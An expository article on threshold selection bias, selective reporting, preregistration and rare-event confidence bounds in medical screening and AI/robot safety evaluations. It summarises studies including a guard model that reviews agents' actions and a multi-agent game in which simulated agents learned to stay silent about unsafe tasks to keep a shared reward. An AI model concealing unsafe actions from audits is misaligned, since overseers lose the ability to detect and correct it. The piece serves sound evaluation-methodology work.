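Medical researchers have measured this bias on real data. The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) has nine questions about symptoms of depression and is scored from 0 to 27. A score at or above the cut-off, usually 10, counts as a positive screen. Researchers check the questionnaire against a diagnostic interview, and many use the same small sample both to find the best cut-off and to report how well it works. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires in which the median study had 194 participants, about 20 of them with depression.

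To measure the bias, they needed a population in which they knew the right answer. They pooled the data of 100 studies, with 44,503 participants and 4,541 cases of major depression, and treated this pool as the whole population. The cut-off with the highest Youden index in the pool was 8, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. (The difference from the usual cut-off may come from pooling studies that used different kinds of interview.)

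They then imitated small studies by drawing participants from the pool at random, putting each one back before the next draw. They drew 1,000 samples each of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 participants. In every sample they found the cut-off with the highest Youden index, as a typical study would, and compared its sensitivity and specificity with the true values for the cut-off of 8. They also calculated the results for a cut-off fixed at 8 in advance. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

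| Participants | Sensitivity, cut-off chosen on the sample | Specificity, cut-off chosen on the sample | Sensitivity, cut-off fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| 200 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| 500 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

With the fixed cut-off, the bias nearly disappears even at 100 participants. Small samples made the results for the fixed cut-off less precise, but choosing a cut-off on the same sample used to evaluate it made the results too good on average.

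Part of the error in sensitivity could reflect a real trade-off, since choosing a lower cut-off when a sample happens to favour one raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Adding the errors in sensitivity and specificity avoids this problem. The sum is 7.0 points at 100 participants and 1.2 points at 1,000. No cut-off has a higher Youden index in the pool than a cut-off of 8, so the sample estimates overstated the true performance of the chosen cut-offs by at least these amounts.

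Specificity barely moved, mainly because most participants weren't depressed. A sample of 100 has about ten people with depression and 90 without. Detecting one more case raises sensitivity by ten points, while correctly ruling out depression in one more person raises specificity by about one. Sensitivity therefore varies much more by chance, and choosing the best cut-off mostly selects for sensitivity that is high by chance. The scores of people without depression also bunch at the low end, with a median of 3, so moving the cut-off changes the result for fewer of them.

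The small average also hides errors that cancel out. In samples where the best cut-off was 5 or lower, specificity was 16 to 17 points below the true value for a cut-off of 8. Where the best cut-off was 11 or higher, specificity was 9 to 11 points above that value.

The chosen cut-off varied from 2 to 21 across samples of 100, and it was the right one, 8, in only 17% of them. Even in those samples, sensitivity was overstated on average, because 8 was more likely to be chosen when it happened to perform well in the sample.

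Researchers often explain such differences by saying that patient groups need different cut-offs. Here all the samples came from the same pool, so chance alone produced the differences. A robot company could make the same mistake by concluding from two small tests that one district needs a stricter threshold than another.

### Publishing only some of the cut-offs

An overlapping team had already studied what happens when researchers publish results for only some of their cut-offs. For *Selective Cutoff Reporting in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2017) obtained the original data on 4,589 patients from 13 studies of the PHQ-9. They combined the results twice, first with only the cut-offs each study had published and then with every cut-off from every study.

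Eleven of the 13 studies had published results for the standard cut-off of 10, and there the two estimates of sensitivity differed by only two percentage points. Between three and six studies had published results for each of the other cut-offs examined, from 7 to 15, and there the estimates differed by 5 to 15 points. Specificity again stayed within one point. Around the standard cut-off, the sensitivities were:

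| Cut-off | Published results only | All the data |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 78% | 89% |
| 10 | 85% | 87% |
| 11 | 92% | 83% |

In a single group of patients, sensitivity can't rise with the cut-off as it does in the published column, because raising the cut-off can only reduce the number of people the questionnaire flags. It rose because each row combined different studies. When the questionnaire missed many cases at 10, the best cut-off was lower and researchers tended to publish results for low cut-offs, but when it caught nearly all the cases, they tended to publish results for 10 and above. The results for low cut-offs therefore came mostly from studies in which the questionnaire performed poorly, and those for high cut-offs from studies in which it performed well.

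Each study reported cut-offs near the one where its questionnaire performed best, but the combined results understated sensitivity below the standard cut-off and overstated it above. A reader looking for the best cut-off would have picked 11 from the published results but 10 from the full data. The differences at individual cut-offs are uncertain, though, because the 95% confidence interval excluded zero at only three of the eight non-standard cut-offs.

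Neupane, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Selective cutoff reporting*, repeated the comparison with 30 studies and 11,773 participants. They found the same pattern but a smaller bias. At cut-offs below 10, published results understated sensitivity by a median of six points, and above 10 they overstated it by seven. The researchers suggest that reporting may have improved, but they also used different rules for including studies, which excluded six of the original 13. This time, specificity was sometimes biased too. At a cut-off of 5, it was 68% in the published results and 54% in the full data.

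They also examined a questionnaire for women during pregnancy and after birth. It has no single standard cut-off, so researchers usually report several between 10 and 13. Within that range, the published results overstated sensitivity by only two or three points. Above 13, where fewer studies had published results, the median overstatement was 14 points. Routinely reporting several cut-offs seems to protect the results at those cut-offs from this bias, but not the results outside the usual range.

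### From questionnaires to robots

The best-of-several effect applies to any noisy measurement, including measurements of autonomous systems. The number of cases of the rarer outcome also matters in both medicine and robotics. A sample of 200 people with 20 cases of depression is small for estimating sensitivity, and a sample of 1,000 robot trips with ten unsafe ones is small for comparing safety, no matter how many of the trips were uneventful.

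The size of the error in the questionnaire studies can't be used to estimate the error in a threshold sweep. Sensitivity is a share of the people with depression, while the unsafe-event rate is a share of all episodes. In the example with ten settings, the error was two percentage points, compared with 6.4 for the questionnaire, but it cut the apparent risk in half. The questionnaire studies also chose cut-offs by the Youden index, which gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. A robot company that chooses the setting with the most deliveries under a safety limit will get a different bias.

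Researchers can calculate the results for every cut-off from one set of completed questionnaires, but evaluators often have to run a robot separately at each setting. Even with identical tasks and seeds, the results of those runs will usually be less alike than the results for neighbouring cut-offs on the same questionnaires, so choosing the best setting can introduce more bias.

Selective reporting is also harder to spot in a robot's results than in the PHQ-9 studies, where rising sensitivity was a clear sign that something was missing. A stricter threshold can make a robot less safe, for example by making it stop in the middle of a crossing, so a rise in collisions like the one in the *AutoAgent0* sweep isn't by itself a sign that results are missing.

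Developers of autonomous systems also have many more chances to choose. Repeating a questionnaire study means recruiting and interviewing hundreds of people again, whereas a company with a simulator can try 100 settings overnight, change the software in the morning and start again. Readers can't judge the company's best result without knowing how many settings it tried, and a report that shows only that result omits the number.

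## Fixing the choices before the results are seen

A dated plan, written before the test, shows readers how many settings a company meant to try and which result it meant to lead with. Developers first build the system and choose its threshold on calibration data. They then write the plan, setting out how they will run and analyse the test. Finally, they run the test once and report everything they planned to report.

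### Keeping test data out of the design

If developers see the test results and then change the software, they have used the test data for calibration, and they need new test data. A careless split causes a milder form of the same problem. If a robot's morning trips on a route go into the calibration data and its afternoon trips on that route go into the test data, the test will be too easy, so all trips on a route should go into the same set.

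*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) kept calibration and test data separate when evaluating a gate for robots that follow written instructions. A language model judges whether an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the gate then executes it, asks a question or refuses. Derner fitted the gate on 432 household instructions and tested it on 441 others, keeping matched pairs, such as a clear and an unsafe version of one task, on the same side of the split. Household instructions used during development went into the calibration data, and Derner excluded development instructions from the other test sets from the evaluation.

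Derner also fixed the penalties for mistakes before scoring the test answers. Executing an unsafe instruction costs 20, asking about an unsafe one costs 2 and asking about a clear one costs 1. These penalties determine the threshold. If an instruction is clear with probability *p* and otherwise unsafe, the average costs are:

- execute: 20(1 − *p*)
- ask: *p* + 2(1 − *p*)

Executing has the lower expected loss only when *p* is above 18/19, or about 95%. This gives the best threshold without a search, but the rule is only as reliable as the model's probabilities.

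However, Derner discloses having drawn up the list of 120 variants, and the rule for choosing among them, after seeing test results. The rule picked CATWAY using calibration data alone. The tests specified in advance were of a simpler gate that relied only on a vote among ten repeated answers from the model. That gate had significantly lower costs in eight of ten comparisons, but with one model it did significantly worse than a plain prompt. CATWAY avoids this failure, so the test data may have influenced its design even though Derner fitted nothing to those data.

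Derner limits the damage by reporting all 120 variants. Derner also corrects for all 2,640 comparisons reported on each test set when comparing CATWAY with the simpler gate. Finding out how much of CATWAY's advantage depends on the old instructions would require testing on new ones.

### What the plan must fix

The plan needs to define an unsafe event and a completed task, and to set the primary measure, the safety limit, the grid of thresholds and the baselines. It also needs rules for exclusions, sample size, stopping and failed runs, which are easier to forget.

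The stopping rule matters because early results are noisy. Suppose a robot's true unsafe-event rate is 4% and the limit is 3%. After 100 trips, the robot has a 43% chance of showing a rate of 3% or less. After 1,000 trips, that chance falls to about 6%. A company that checks every 100 trips and stops at the first passing result will therefore pass at least 43% of the time.

Many runs can fail. In Derner's study, 21.8% of the plans a comparison agent wrote on the household test with one of the models were too long to read in full. Derner counted each of them as a question to the user, then checked that leaving them out barely changed the comparison with CATWAY. A developer who chose between these two rules after seeing the results could pick the one that made their agent look better.

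For the two delivery robots, a short plan could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unsafe event | Contact with a person, animal, vehicle or fixed object. Injuries also get a separate count. |
| Completed delivery | The meal reaches the right door within 45 minutes. A trip that ends in a handover is unfinished. |
| Primary measure | Completion rate on the street, at the threshold chosen on calibration data |
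| Safety limit | Unsafe events on at most 3% of street trips. A robot above the limit fails, whatever its other settings show. |
| Threshold grid | Eight settings per robot in a simulator, from always acting to always deferring |
| Baselines | Always acting, always deferring, and deferring at random as often as the chosen threshold does, all in the simulator |
| Exclusions | Only trips that the customer cancels before the robot leaves |
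| Sample size | 1,000 street trips per robot, and 1,000 simulated trips per setting and baseline |
| Stopping rule | Nobody calculates any rates before the last trip. If a serious injury ends the test early, the report gives the results up to then. |
| Failed runs | A breakdown or lost connection counts as an unfinished trip. Only a fault in the test equipment allows a repeat, and the report lists every repeat. |

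Suppose A's maker chooses the middle setting and A has an unsafe event on 31 of its 1,000 street trips. Without a plan, the maker could exclude a trip made in a storm as untypical, or make the safe-completion rate the main result instead. Under this plan, A fails by one trip. A maker who wants more margin can aim for 2% when choosing the threshold on calibration data. It is a separate statistical question whether 30 unsafe trips in 1,000 would show that A's true rate is below 3%.

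### Safety Sentry

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, chose thresholds on their test data and also ran a separate check. They trained a small language model, Safety Sentry, to review each action that an office agent proposes, such as sharing a file or resetting a password. This guard model lets the agent execute actions that are clearly safe, asks the user about those that are uncertain or have major consequences, and refuses harmful ones.

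The guard refuses whenever refusal is its most probable decision. Otherwise it compares the probabilities of the other two:

*q* = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

It executes the action if *q* is at least τ and asks a question if *q* is lower. Raising τ produces more questions but never changes a refusal.

Chen and colleagues measure two opposite errors. The over-ask rate is the share of actions labelled safe to execute that the guard asks about. The under-ask rate is the share of actions labelled as needing a question that the guard executes without asking. Harmful actions are excluded from both rates and measured separately. The guard refused 92.7% of them.

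They swept τ on the test set, which has 1,436 actions, and named three operating points:

- autonomous: a low threshold with an over-ask rate of at most 5%
- balanced: the threshold with the smallest sum of the two error rates
- conservative: a high threshold with an under-ask rate of at most 5%

The balanced point, at τ = 0.68, had an over-ask rate of 5.05% and an under-ask rate of 4.96%. Counting all three decisions, the guard was right on 91.0% of actions. The balanced point meets the limit for the conservative point and just misses the limit for the autonomous point. One action changes either rate by about 0.2 percentage points, so a single different decision could have changed either result. The labels are a larger source of uncertainty, because human agreement with them was 92%, which means people disagreed with the labels more often than the guard made either error.

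Choosing τ on the test data makes the balanced point look better than it is. The effect is probably small because τ is a single number, every setting is tested on the same actions, and about 1,040 actions count towards the two error rates.

The thresholds for individual services are more doubtful. The balanced τ was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database service and 0.38 for a ticketing system. Chen and colleagues conclude that riskier services settle at stricter thresholds. But the balanced point weights the two errors equally on every service, so it doesn't reflect how much harm an error would do. The differences may come from how the guard's probabilities are spread on each service, or from chance, which would put three unrelated numbers in the predicted order one time in six.

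The plot also shows 18 other models, each as a single point. For each one, Safety Sentry has a threshold at which both of its error rates are lower. Chen and colleagues explain that the companies behind the closed models do not release the probabilities needed for a sweep. This does not explain why the open-weight models also have single points, since anyone running them can read their probabilities. Safety Sentry was also trained on 7,767 actions labelled the same way as the test set, while the other models had only a written prompt.

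The comparison is less one-sided on an email service kept out of the training data, where Safety Sentry had a lower under-ask rate than Claude Opus 4.7 (7.7% against 20.5%) but a higher over-ask rate (16.5% against 11.5%). The published rates for this service also seem to come from different sets of labels. Of the service's 198 actions, the number labelled safe to execute should be the same for every model, but Llama-3.2-3B's over-ask rate of 81.44% fits 79 out of 97, while Ministral-3B's rate of 39.74% fits 31 out of 78. Freezing the labels before running any model would prevent this mismatch.

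In the separate rerun, Chen and colleagues chose the threshold on validation data, which serves as calibration data here. This avoids tuning the threshold on the test set, and the rerun gives a better estimate of what a customer should expect than the three named points do. The comparison with the other models is still unfair because their thresholds remain unexplored, and the rerun does not resolve uncertain or inconsistent labels.

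### Pre-specified and exploratory cut-offs

Researchers who evaluate medical tests have a rule for results like the three named points. The STARD 2015 guidelines for studies of diagnostic accuracy require authors to define and justify each cut-off and say whether it was pre-specified or exploratory. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* (Pigg, Nagendrababu et al., 2024) builds on STARD for dentists who treat the inside of the tooth.

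These guidelines govern reporting, so researchers can still search for a better cut-off. Pigg and colleagues reprint a model example from a study of children's front teeth. Its researchers wanted to find out whether a laser measurement of blood flow was more accurate than the usual tests, and to identify the right cut-off for it. Under STARD's rule, a cut-off found this way is exploratory, and its accuracy needs checking on other children.

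Pigg and colleagues also note that researchers who test a hypothesis about accuracy usually set a minimum acceptable sensitivity or specificity in advance. The city's 3% limit has the same purpose. If the study is in a public registry, the abstract must give its registration number so that editors and readers can find the original record.

By this standard, Safety Sentry's three named points are exploratory. The threshold in the rerun could count as pre-specified if Chen and colleagues fixed the rule for choosing it before they scored the test set.

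### One primary comparison

A plan doesn't have to anticipate every analysis. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, fixed one comparison before training and did not present their other analyses as planned. They trained teams of simulated agents that share a reward for completed tasks, even unsafe ones. Any agent that witnesses a task can stop it by reporting, and random audits fine agents that stay silent about unsafe tasks. Every team had learned to stay silent before the audits began.

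The primary comparison concerned which agents share a neural network. In one arrangement, agents that witnessed the same task learned with different networks. The other kept the same group sizes and audits but shuffled the agents among the groups. Teams completed 51.20% of unsafe tasks in the first arrangement and 84.79% in the second, a difference of 33.59 percentage points (95% interval 21.03 to 45.13). Casheekar and Tangirala call every other comparison in this set of experiments descriptive and mark the controls they designed later.

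The primary comparison used audits designed for the separated witnesses. In a later control that gave the shuffled groups audits designed for them, the difference fell to 26.03 points. When both arrangements also had twice the audit budget, it fell to 4.78 points, with an interval that included zero.

Another later control worked better than the arrangement in the primary comparison. In it, all the agents shared one network and acted on a single random draw, so they either all reported or all stayed silent. All 48 of these runs ended with less than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate tasks completed, compared with nine of the 48 runs with separated witnesses.

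The labels show readers that the most successful method was an afterthought and should be tested separately, and that the primary result depends heavily on the audit budget. If Casheekar and Tangirala had been free to choose their headline after seeing the results, they could have led with the 48 successes and left out the 4.78 points.

### Evidence from registered reports

The registered report is the strictest form of planning in science. Researchers submit their question, methods and analysis plan to a journal before they collect data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025).

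Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers but in only 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports reduce two kinds of bias, because journals can't reject a study for its negative result and researchers have less freedom to adjust the analysis until the result is positive.

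The 52-percentage-point gap doesn't measure that bias, because nobody assigned studies to the two formats at random. Researchers may choose a registered report when they expect a negative result to be hard to publish, for example when they replicate a finding they doubt. Such studies would produce fewer positive results even without the bias.

The two samples also came from different sources. In an earlier version of the study, described in *Positive result rates in psychology*, the team found the standard papers by searching psychology and psychiatry journals for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis". The registered reports came from a list kept by the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit. Authors who announce that they are testing a hypothesis may be more likely than others to report that their results supported it.

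*Preregistration in practice* cites two other comparisons that found smaller gaps. Both combined registered reports with studies that had only a recorded plan. In one, 64% of the studies with plans had positive results, compared with 79% of those without. In the second, the figures were 48% and 66%. A plan alone may have less effect than a plan with guaranteed publication, though the comparisons used different samples.

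A robot maker can follow its plan perfectly and still publish the results only when its robot passes. The city can prevent this by making publication a condition of the test.

### Objections to plans

A plan only limits what researchers can present as a planned result, though some researchers worry that plans get in the way of discovery. In a registered report, researchers may add exploratory analyses after seeing the data, as long as they label them as exploratory.

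There is some evidence that registered reports aren't duller than other papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 standard papers on similar topics. They rated the two kinds about equally novel and creative, and the registered reports much higher for the rigour of their methods and analysis. But the reviewers could judge only studies that had been carried out, so their ratings don't account for ideas that researchers dropped because planning took too long.

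Plans are often too vague. For example, "We will evaluate safety over a range of thresholds" allows almost any headline result. A plan is precise enough if two engineers working separately from the same logs would calculate the same primary result. The simplest way to achieve this is to write the analysis program before the test and try it on calibration data.

Companies can also ignore a plan or quietly rewrite it. A file on the company's own computer does little to prevent this, so the city or a public registry should hold a dated copy, and somebody has to compare it with the final report. Registered reports allow only minor changes, which the editor must approve, and the officials could apply the same rule to the robot test plans. They could also keep the test routes secret until the day of the test, so that companies can't tune their robots to them.

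### Disclosing deviations

Evaluators sometimes have to depart from their plan. Suppose flooding closes a district after 700 trips, and the remaining trips there can't take place. The evaluators should quote the original rule in the report, describe the change and the reason for it, and say whether anybody had seen the results when they decided on it. They should also give the primary result both ways where possible, for example with the missing trips counted as unfinished and with them left out, because readers need to know if the robot passes only under the new rule. The deviation hardly matters if the robot passes either way.

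Derner's main analysis treated 198 instructions from a test set written by other researchers as independent, although some were near-duplicates. When Derner grouped the near-duplicates, 23 of the 24 significant differences remained significant. For the other, between CATWAY and a prompt that stated the penalties, the adjusted p-value rose from 0.027 to 0.056, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Because Derner reports both analyses, readers can see which result depends on treating the instructions as independent and discount it.

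The timing of a change matters more than its size. A company that discovers a faulty collision sensor on the second day and replaces it before anyone has looked at the results does little harm. If the company decides after the last trip that the sensor was too sensitive and removes nine collisions, it has changed the definition of an unsafe event after seeing the results. Even if the company is right about the sensor, the report should keep the original count as the primary result and present the corrected count next to it as exploratory.

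### Guidance on AI evaluation

Official guidance on AI evaluation is recent and only partly covers systems like these. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models, AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March 2026. NIST acknowledges in its call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

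A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover tests of agents. It says that many of its practices apply to agents too, but that testing them raises further questions, such as how reliably an agent behaves and how to isolate it from other systems. For those questions, it refers evaluators to other documents, including NIST's AI 800-2 and an example protocol from METR.

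In August 2026, NIST published another draft, which covers agents as well as other kinds of AI. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments around their own test objectives. That suits a city with a particular safety limit in mind, but an organisation that designs its own test has more choices to make, and so more reason to record them before the test begins.

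PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported in July 2026 that NIST had also started a programme to test models on data their developers have never seen, beginning with models that process images and text. Hidden data stops developers from tuning a threshold on the test set, but a company can still quote only its best score afterwards unless the organiser publishes all of them.

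## Uncertainty when unsafe events are rare

Even when a company keeps to its plan, a rate from 1,000 trips is only an estimate. If robot A has 30 unsafe trips in 1,000, its observed rate meets the city's 3% limit. But the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 2.0% to 4.3%, so the test doesn't show that the true rate is below 3%. A would need 20 or fewer unsafe trips to show that with 95% confidence, since a robot with a true rate of exactly 3% would have that few only 3.3% of the time.

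The strict end of a trade-off curve is the least certain in relative terms. For small rates, the typical chance error is roughly 1/√*k* of the rate itself, where *k* is the number of unsafe episodes. It is about 11% of the rate with 80 unsafe episodes and about 31% with ten. For A's three settings, the exact intervals are:

| Setting | Unsafe trips in 1,000 | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
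|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 80 | 6.4% to 9.9% | 1.5 |
| Middle | 30 | 2.0% to 4.3% | 2.1 |
| Strict | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 3.8 |

The strict interval is the narrowest in percentage points, but it includes true rates from half to nearly twice the observed one. If the true rate were at the upper end, 1.8%, there would be a 2.5% chance of ten or fewer unsafe trips, and if it were at the lower end, there would be the same chance of ten or more. The usual shortcut, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.4% to 1.6%, which makes the robot look safer than the data justify.

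### When nothing goes wrong

A test with no unsafe events still leaves room for a substantial risk. If the true rate is *p* and the episodes are independent, the chance of *n* clean episodes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. This "rule of three" means that 300 clean episodes rule out only rates above about 1%.

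*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the exact formula to plan small medical trials. Up to 31% of patients on an initial dose of the cancer drug cisplatin are expected to lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. That result is enough to justify a larger trial, but not enough to conclude that the treatment is safe.

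Drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three to subgroups too, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only 60 of a robot's 300 clean trips took place at night, the bound for night trips is about 5%. According to the same guide, using the bound to label how common a side effect is can make an unobserved one look more common than it is. Similarly, a bound of 1% doesn't mean that the robot probably has an unsafe event on one trip in 100.

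*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which sets out a protocol for AI evaluation, found no false positives among 20 components and reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate. The check passed because this limit was below the 20% tolerance fixed in advance. The paper states that this result doesn't mean its evaluator has no false positives.

As harms get rarer, the number of episodes needed soon becomes impractical. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean episodes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any maximum number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is uninformative. The measured rate depends on the scoring rule, so a stricter judge that also flags borderline answers can raise it enough to detect in a feasible number of trials. Counting a robot's near misses helps in the same way.

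A low rate per attempt can also add up to a high risk. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that must pass four steps to complete a dangerous task, and an evaluation in which it fails all ten attempts at each step. They calculate that if every failure sends the agent back to the start, it could make at least 169 attempts at single steps in deployment before the bound on its chance of completing the task exceeds 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it could make only ten.

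### How many episodes a comparison needs

Suppose one robot has a true unsafe-event rate of 1% and another has 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a test at the usual 5% level, evaluators need about this many episodes per robot:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Distinguishing a robot that has unsafe events in 1% of episodes from one that has them in 2% takes about 2,300 episodes per robot. With 1,000 episodes each, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 45%, even though one robot has twice the rate of the other. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500 episodes per robot.

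The officials' data are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. At the strict settings, each robot had ten unsafe trips, but the 95% interval for the difference between their rates extends about 0.9 percentage points on either side of zero. B's 8.2-point lead in completion at those settings is much clearer, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 12.6 points. At the middle settings, A's leads of one point on safety and three on completion could both be due to chance if the robots made separate trips.

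### Comparing systems on the same tasks

Running both robots on the same trips can make a comparison more precise. Suppose a simulator gives them the same 1,000 trips at their middle settings, and 25 trips are unsafe for both robots, five only for A, and 15 only for B. If the robots were equally safe, each of the 20 trips that were unsafe for only one robot would be as likely to be unsafe for A as for B, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time. The interval for B's extra risk is 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. With separate trips, it would be −0.6 to 2.6.

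Pairing helps more when the systems tend to do badly on the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons for language models because their scores on the same questions are usually somewhat correlated. By Miller's formula, a correlation of 0.5 between two sets of scores with equal variance halves the variance of the difference. The paper's worked example gives a reduction of a third, which doesn't follow from the formula. If the robots never had an unsafe event on the same trip, pairing would give almost no benefit.

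Repeated runs of one task need different treatment because their outcomes may be correlated. *BARC-Bench* gives each agent five attempts per task, and an agent that deletes the wrong file once may well do so again. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks then provide less information than one attempt at each of 500 tasks. If the outcomes of two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 500 attempts provide about as much information as 167 independent ones. *BARC-Bench* also reports the share of tasks on which all five attempts were free of violations, which makes the task the unit of measurement.

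Miller shows how large the effect can be with real results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 0.44 points when the calculation treated every question as independent and 1.34 points when it grouped questions by passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another researcher's finding that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

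One remedy is to resample by task. A program draws tasks at random from the test, with replacement, and keeps all attempts at a drawn task together. It recalculates the unsafe-event rate, repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this, and researchers who test air-traffic alerts also use a form of resampling. The method fails when there are no unsafe events, because every resample also has none and the interval is zero to zero. The rule of three still works if it is applied to the number of tasks. Five clean attempts at each of 60 tasks then give an upper bound of about 5%, compared with 1% for 300 separate tasks.

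### One threshold or the whole curve

A 95% interval at one threshold applies only to that threshold. The more thresholds a company plots, the more likely it is that at least one interval misses the true rate. A 95% band for the whole curve must contain the true rates at all the plotted thresholds at once, 95% of the time. For ten thresholds, a simple method is to use a 99.5% interval at each. With ten unsafe trips in 1,000, this widens the interval from 0.5–1.8% to about 0.3–2.25%.

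An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for choosing the threshold on the same data. In the earlier example of ten equally safe settings with a true rate of 4%, the 95% interval for a setting fixed in advance has about a 1% chance of lying entirely below 4% after 200 episodes. If the company picks the setting with the lowest observed rate, the chance is about 12%.

A confidence band is more reliable than an ordinary interval here because it covers all the thresholds together, including the chosen one. But it doesn't correct the measured rate of unsafe events at the chosen threshold, which is still too low on average. It also doesn't account for changes to the metric, the subset of routes or the software, or for earlier sweeps that the company left out. A fresh test at the chosen threshold avoids the bias in the rate, and an ordinary interval is enough for that test.

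A confidence band that covers every possible threshold, rather than just ten, can be too wide to be useful. If evaluators can calculate the result for any threshold from one set of 1,000 logged decisions, a standard band extends 4.3 percentage points above and below the observed unsafe-event rate. Even if they observed no unsafe events, the band would reach 4.3%, so they could not use it to show that a robot meets a 3% limit.

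### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for choosing a threshold that meets a risk limit with a stated probability. The user sets the limit, such as unsafe events on at most 3% of trips, and the acceptable chance of error, such as 5%. For each candidate threshold, the method tests the hypothesis that the true risk is above the limit. It keeps the thresholds for which the calibration data provide strong enough evidence against this hypothesis, after correcting for the number of tests.

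Suppose A's maker tries five settings on 1,000 calibration trips each. The p-value is the chance of seeing so few unsafe trips if the true rate were exactly 3%. The figures are invented:

| Completion rate | Unsafe trips in 1,000 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 76.2% | 30 | 0.55 |
| 70.0% | 22 | 0.077 |
| 65.0% | 18 | 0.012 |
| 59.0% | 15 | 0.0017 |
| 48.4% | 10 | below 0.0001 |

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value must be at most 0.01. Only the settings with 15 and 10 unsafe trips pass. The chance of keeping any setting with a true unsafe rate above 3% is at most 5%, so the maker can choose the passing setting with the higher completion rate, 59.0%, without further correction. The guarantee covers only the safety limit, and the maker still needs test data to report both rates.

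The maker can do better by fixing the order of the tests before seeing the data. It starts with the strictest setting, tests each one at the full 5% level and stops at the first that fails. This adds the setting with 18 unsafe trips to those that pass, so completion rises to 65.0%. Choosing the most permissive setting with an observed rate of at most 3% would give 76.2%, but with no guarantee. With 1,000 trips per setting, the guarantee therefore lowers completion by more than 11 points. More calibration trips would reduce this loss.

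The method allows risk to rise and fall as the threshold gets stricter, which suits a robot that becomes less safe when it stops partway through a crossing. But if the strictest threshold fails, a test that starts there stops immediately and accepts no thresholds. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting at several points and dividing the 5% between them. They also simulated a risk that was lowest in the middle of the range, with 5,000 data points and a risk limit of 20%. Both Bonferroni and the fixed order yielded acceptable thresholds, while a band over the whole range yielded none.

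### Related guarantees

An older method, selection with guaranteed risk, works in a similar way for classifiers that may decline to answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, search for the threshold with the greatest coverage. They calculate an exact upper bound on the error rate at each step and divide the permitted chance of failure by the number of steps. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, they set a limit of 1% errors among the accepted answers, with a 0.1% chance of failure. The classifier answered 78.6% of the new photographs and was wrong on 0.92% of those. *When should we trust the annotation?* uses the method to identify molecules, because a threshold that just meets the target on old data can miss it on new data.

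This limits selective risk, so a delivery company that wants to limit its unsafe-event rate would need to apply the test to whole trips, as in the example above.

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee but usually permits a less strict threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the most permissive threshold that satisfies a slightly adjusted limit. For unsafe trips, the condition is:

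(unsafe calibration trips + 1) / (calibration trips + 1) ≤ risk limit

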